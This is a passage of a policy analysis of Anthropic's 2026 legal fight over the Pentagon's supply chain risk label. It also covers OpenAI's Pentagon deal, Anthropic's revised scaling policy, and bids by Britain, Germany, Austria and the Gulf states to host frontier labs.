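In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the administration had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum about the risk of hidden backdoors, but by the summer the government no longer disputed that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running on military systems. The memorandum's author had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the label, that the two sides were "very close". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors. She had first suspended all these measures in March.

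The Washington court took a broader view of what counts as a risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that a company can be a supply chain risk without any bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. On this reading, training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulating it. The majority also held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the president and the defence secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

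Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that the law was about deceit and sabotage, and that it did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. If she is right about its effect, the ruling has weakened the red lines of every American lab that sells to the military.

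The label still in force is much narrower than Hegseth announced in February. Government lawyers told Lin's court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. MeriTalk reported that the Washington court described the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained" when it refused in April to suspend the other label.

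On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant it.

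Winning the case might not bring back the Pentagon's work. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had kept both of the red lines the Pentagon objected to, and by October the Pentagon had stopped using its tools altogether, according to a BBC report that Prensa Libre reprinted as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

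### What sustained the refusal

There is no record of Anthropic threatening to leave the United States. Lin's account of three months of emails and meetings includes no such threat. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and he repeated the offer in his public refusal. Duffy quotes that refusal at length in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Anthropic could have made a threat in private, but Trump and Hegseth published their complaints in detail and would have had strong reason to mention it.

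A threat to leave would probably have hurt Anthropic. Most of the computers it relied on were in America, and Trump was already threatening "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the handover. Leaving could also have weakened its legal position. Lin's ruling rests largely on the constitutional rights to free speech and fair process, which foreign organisations acting abroad generally can't claim. An American subsidiary would keep those rights, but a foreign parent company that set its red lines might not have them.

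Anthropic refused on 26 February and didn't sue until 9 March, so the courts can't explain its initial refusal. But they did make it much easier for Anthropic to keep refusing. Within a month of Hegseth's announcement, Lin had suspended the ban that threatened Anthropic's dealings with its largest suppliers.

Customers were probably more important than the offers from abroad. The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $100 million a year for two years, roughly 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $14 billion in February. The label put far more at risk. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about it, and the company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But Chatham House noted that more people were downloading Claude after the refusal, and by May annualised revenue had more than tripled. Anthropic's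 alternative to the Pentagon contract was its commercial business, which it could keep without moving abroad.

The role of staff is harder to judge. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and many of its employees joined because of that purpose, so some researchers might have left if it had given in. But Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so an employee who cared about the red lines had few better places to go. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a legal brief warning that the government's measures would discourage professional debate, which shows sympathy across the industry but not a readiness to resign.

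Turning down the contract was itself an exit in the broad sense that Clark and colleagues use, but it did not make the Pentagon give way, because the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. Other parts of the government were less willing to do without Anthropic. In April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use its Mythos model, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Being hard to replace seems to have led some parts of the government to deal with Anthropic again, but it didn't win the company the disputed clause.

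### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It described three red lines, nominally one more than Anthropic had asked for: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions.

The wording was weaker than the list suggests. OpenAI accepted that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, and tied its limits largely to existing law and policy. Amodei had objected that existing law does not deal with what AI makes possible, so a limit based on that law does not address his concern. OpenAI also relied on safeguards such as running the models only in the cloud and keeping its own cleared staff involved. These could be more useful than a contract term, since Anthropic had no way to check that the Pentagon was obeying its terms.

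Duffy found only one way for OpenAI to enforce its agreement, the right to end the contract. Anthropic had assumed it could end its contract too. According to Constantin, a presidential memo in June made that harder by barring suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. If that rule covers a supplier that ends its contract because the government broke a promise, OpenAI would need the government's approval to use its only remedy.

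After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei had called the agreement "safety theater" in a memo to staff, though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge. The amendment suggests that public pressure can raise a lab's standard a little even after it has signed. But the deal's main effect was still to give the Pentagon an immediate replacement for Anthropic, which could have moved its entire operation to Europe without changing what the American military could do.

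### The dropped commitment to pause

On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Since 2023 the policy had committed Anthropic to stop training more capable models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. The new version dropped the commitment to stop unilaterally.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting weights from a determined foreign state, might be beyond any single company. And governments had mostly not adopted the regulation that Anthropic had hoped would follow its example. In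 place of the old promise, Anthropic committed to publishing a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. It also committed to delaying development in a narrower case, when it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The reasons Anthropic gave for the change are mainly about competitors, and they closely match Gan's result that a lab improves safety little by slowing down alone. The Pentagon may seem to have played a part because of the timing, but Hegseth's demand was about how the military could use Claude, and a pause in training was not part of the dispute.

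In the same week, Anthropic kept its limits on use but loosened its promise to pause development. The bargaining model is too simple for this case because it gives a lab a single preferred standard, L. Anthropic gave up some customers by keeping the limits on use, but it could have fallen behind other labs if it had kept the promise to pause. Moving to another country would not have removed the competition that Anthropic blamed for the change.

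### Proposals from Germany, Britain and Austria

The first foreign proposal came in March, when a German politician suggested bringing Anthropic to Germany. A single politician can't commit a government's money, electricity or army, so this was closer to an invitation than an offer. The likely attraction for Germany was having its own frontier lab, because it depends on American models. Anthropic did not move. It had announced a Munich office the previous November, before the dispute became public, so that office was not a result of the proposal.

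Britain took a more practical approach in April, when officials drew up plans for Anthropic to expand its London office and list its shares in London as well as in the United States. Both ideas mainly reflected what Britain wanted. London's stock exchange had been losing prominent companies to New York, most painfully the chip designer Arm, which chose an American listing in 2023 despite lobbying by the British government. Anthropic's listing would have given London a share of the largest stock market flotation in history.

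Britain got the larger office, but the government's plans probably didn't make the difference, since OpenAI and other AI companies were expanding in London at the same time. Anthropic went public in November, but in America. Neither a larger British office nor a British listing would have done much to protect its red lines, because the weights would have stayed on American servers.

Austria wrote to the European Commission in June. Going through the Commission made sense because a country of nine million people can't power and pay for a frontier lab alone, and the Commission was planning several very large computing centres. But construction had not begun, and the Commission could not have promised that a European army would respect Anthropic's limits, the most important question in the Pentagon dispute, because the European Union's treaties leave national security to its member states. Austria's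 letter has not led to any known move by the company.

None of these offers took a form that could protect a red line. That would require a law, a treaty or at least a contract with the host country's defence ministry, but Anthropic had only one politician's proposal, a set of officials' plans and a letter between governments. The offers also came after Anthropic had refused, so they can't have given it the confidence to refuse.

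### Compute deals in the Gulf

The Gulf states, unlike the Europeans, have been able to offer labs a large amount of compute soon. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, one of which is for OpenAI's Stargate site. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. In November 2025 Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state, agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI.

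Cheap energy, fast construction and state money strongly attract a lab that is short of compute. They are much less useful to a lab that wants to escape the US government's control, because the government keeps its leverage over the chips and the companies that run them. The Emirates also agreed to pay for data centres in the United States as part of the arrangement. These deals let labs grow abroad with the US government's approval, which it could withdraw.

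Anthropic had its own objections to the Gulf. Amodei told staff in a July 2025 memo, published by Wired, that the company would seek investment from Gulf states even though this would probably enrich dictators. He still opposed building large training clusters there, because he thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments control over part of the AI supply chain. A strict lab may therefore rule out the hosts with the most to offer. The United Arab Emirates also surveils its own residents extensively, so a lab with a red line against mass surveillance would move closer to the use it objects to if it relocated there.

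OpenAI and xAI accepted Gulf compute without giving up their American bases, so the deals are weak evidence about relocation. They do show that a serious inducement consists of power, chips and capital, and that a bigger office and a dual listing are small by comparison.

### What a host wants from a lab

Access to models is the motive that has grown most in 2026. In June the American export order cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, and Constantin notes that Indian developers lost them overnight. That gives other governments good reason to want a lab in their own jurisdiction. To secure access, a host needs data centres on its soil and the legal right to keep using the models that run in them, as well as the lab's headquarters. Such a host has little reason to object to a red line on autonomous weapons as long as its hospitals and companies can use the model.

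Jobs are a weaker reason for governments to court a frontier lab than politicians tend to suggest. A lab employs a few thousand people, and data centres need few staff once they are running. Governments also often pay for investments that would have happened anyway, so a host could easily spend a great deal on offices that a growing company already planned to open. Prestige costs less to obtain and may explain more of the offers, since proposals to rescue a famous company from an American president attract attention at home whether or not the company comes.

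Of the motives for hosting a lab, security use bears most directly on red lines, because a country that wants a lab for its own defence would sooner or later want its help with weapons and intelligence. European governments are rearming because of Russia and doubt that they can rely on the United States. The French lab Mistral already works with France's armed forces. A country that attracted Anthropic for its defence would have much the same reasons as the Pentagon to resent a supplier's veto.

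Hosts probably have several of these motives at once, and the mix can change after the lab arrives. Before the move, the technology ministry, which wants investment, would do most of the negotiating. Vernon's obsolescing bargain suggests that the change would matter once the data centres were running, because the defence and interior ministries would then have a supplier that could not easily leave.

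### Whether a host would make the same demand

Constantin argues that the dispute could not take the same form in Europe because the AI Act exempts military systems. A European lab that refused a military use would be relying on its contract, with no label to challenge and no regulator to appeal to. Constantin is right about the AI Act, but European governments have other ways to compel a company. France widened its power to requisition companies for national defence in 2023. In April 2025 the British Parliament passed a law in one day that let ministers direct how a Chinese-owned steelworks was run.

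The three countries that courted Anthropic differ considerably on autonomous weapons. Austria is militarily neutral and in 2023 sponsored the first United Nations General Assembly resolution on them. It is the least likely of the three to demand that a lab build such weapons, but also the least able to host a lab. Germany supports keeping humans in control of lethal force but is buying AI-guided attack drones from its own start-ups. Britain has long said it doesn't intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but it opposes a treaty to ban them and plans to make its forces much more autonomous. Britain's position could be compatible with Anthropic's red line for now, but that depends on how much human involvement the government considers enough, and it might accept less in a war.

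Surveillance would be the harder issue in Britain. British intelligence agencies have legal powers to collect communications in bulk, and the dispute with Apple suggests that the government will press companies for more access. Anthropic's contractual limit covered only the surveillance of Americans, so if the company moved to London and kept that wording, British agencies could use Claude to surveil British residents without breaching it. If Anthropic extended the limit to Britons, it might have the same dispute with the British government that it had with the American one.

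A host could reduce these worries by writing the lab's right to refuse into law before the lab moved. A later parliament could repeal the law, but it would still be stronger than anything Anthropic is known to have received. A host with no plans to make such demands would give up little by passing it. If a government were unwilling to pass it, the lab would learn something about that government's intentions.

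### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

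The call's general principle of human oversight fits Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons in spirit, since both require a human decision, but it isn't a promise about military contracts. The call was mainly about losing control of powerful AI, and an army could claim to meet the principle by having an officer approve targets that a model had chosen. The principle doesn't support Anthropic's other red line, against mass surveillance, because such surveillance can take place under complete human control.

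The call is compatible with Britain's efforts to attract labs, partly because it demands little of them yet. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so a lab expanding in London faces no new duties in the meantime. A strong compact could change that by restricting work on AI systems that improve their successors, which frontier labs consider central to staying ahead. Anthropic, which has just dropped its promise to pause alone, might welcome a rule that also bound its competitors, but it would have reason to avoid a country that imposed such a rule by itself. A lab that came to Britain to protect its limits on military use could then find that the government wanted stricter limits on development than the lab did.

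A host government can also change quickly. Keir Starmer was prime minister in April, when officials drew up the plans to attract Anthropic, and Burnham held the office by November. A lab that had accepted those plans and begun building would already be dealing with a different prime minister, long before it could switch on its first chips, though the two governments may well want the same things from AI companies.
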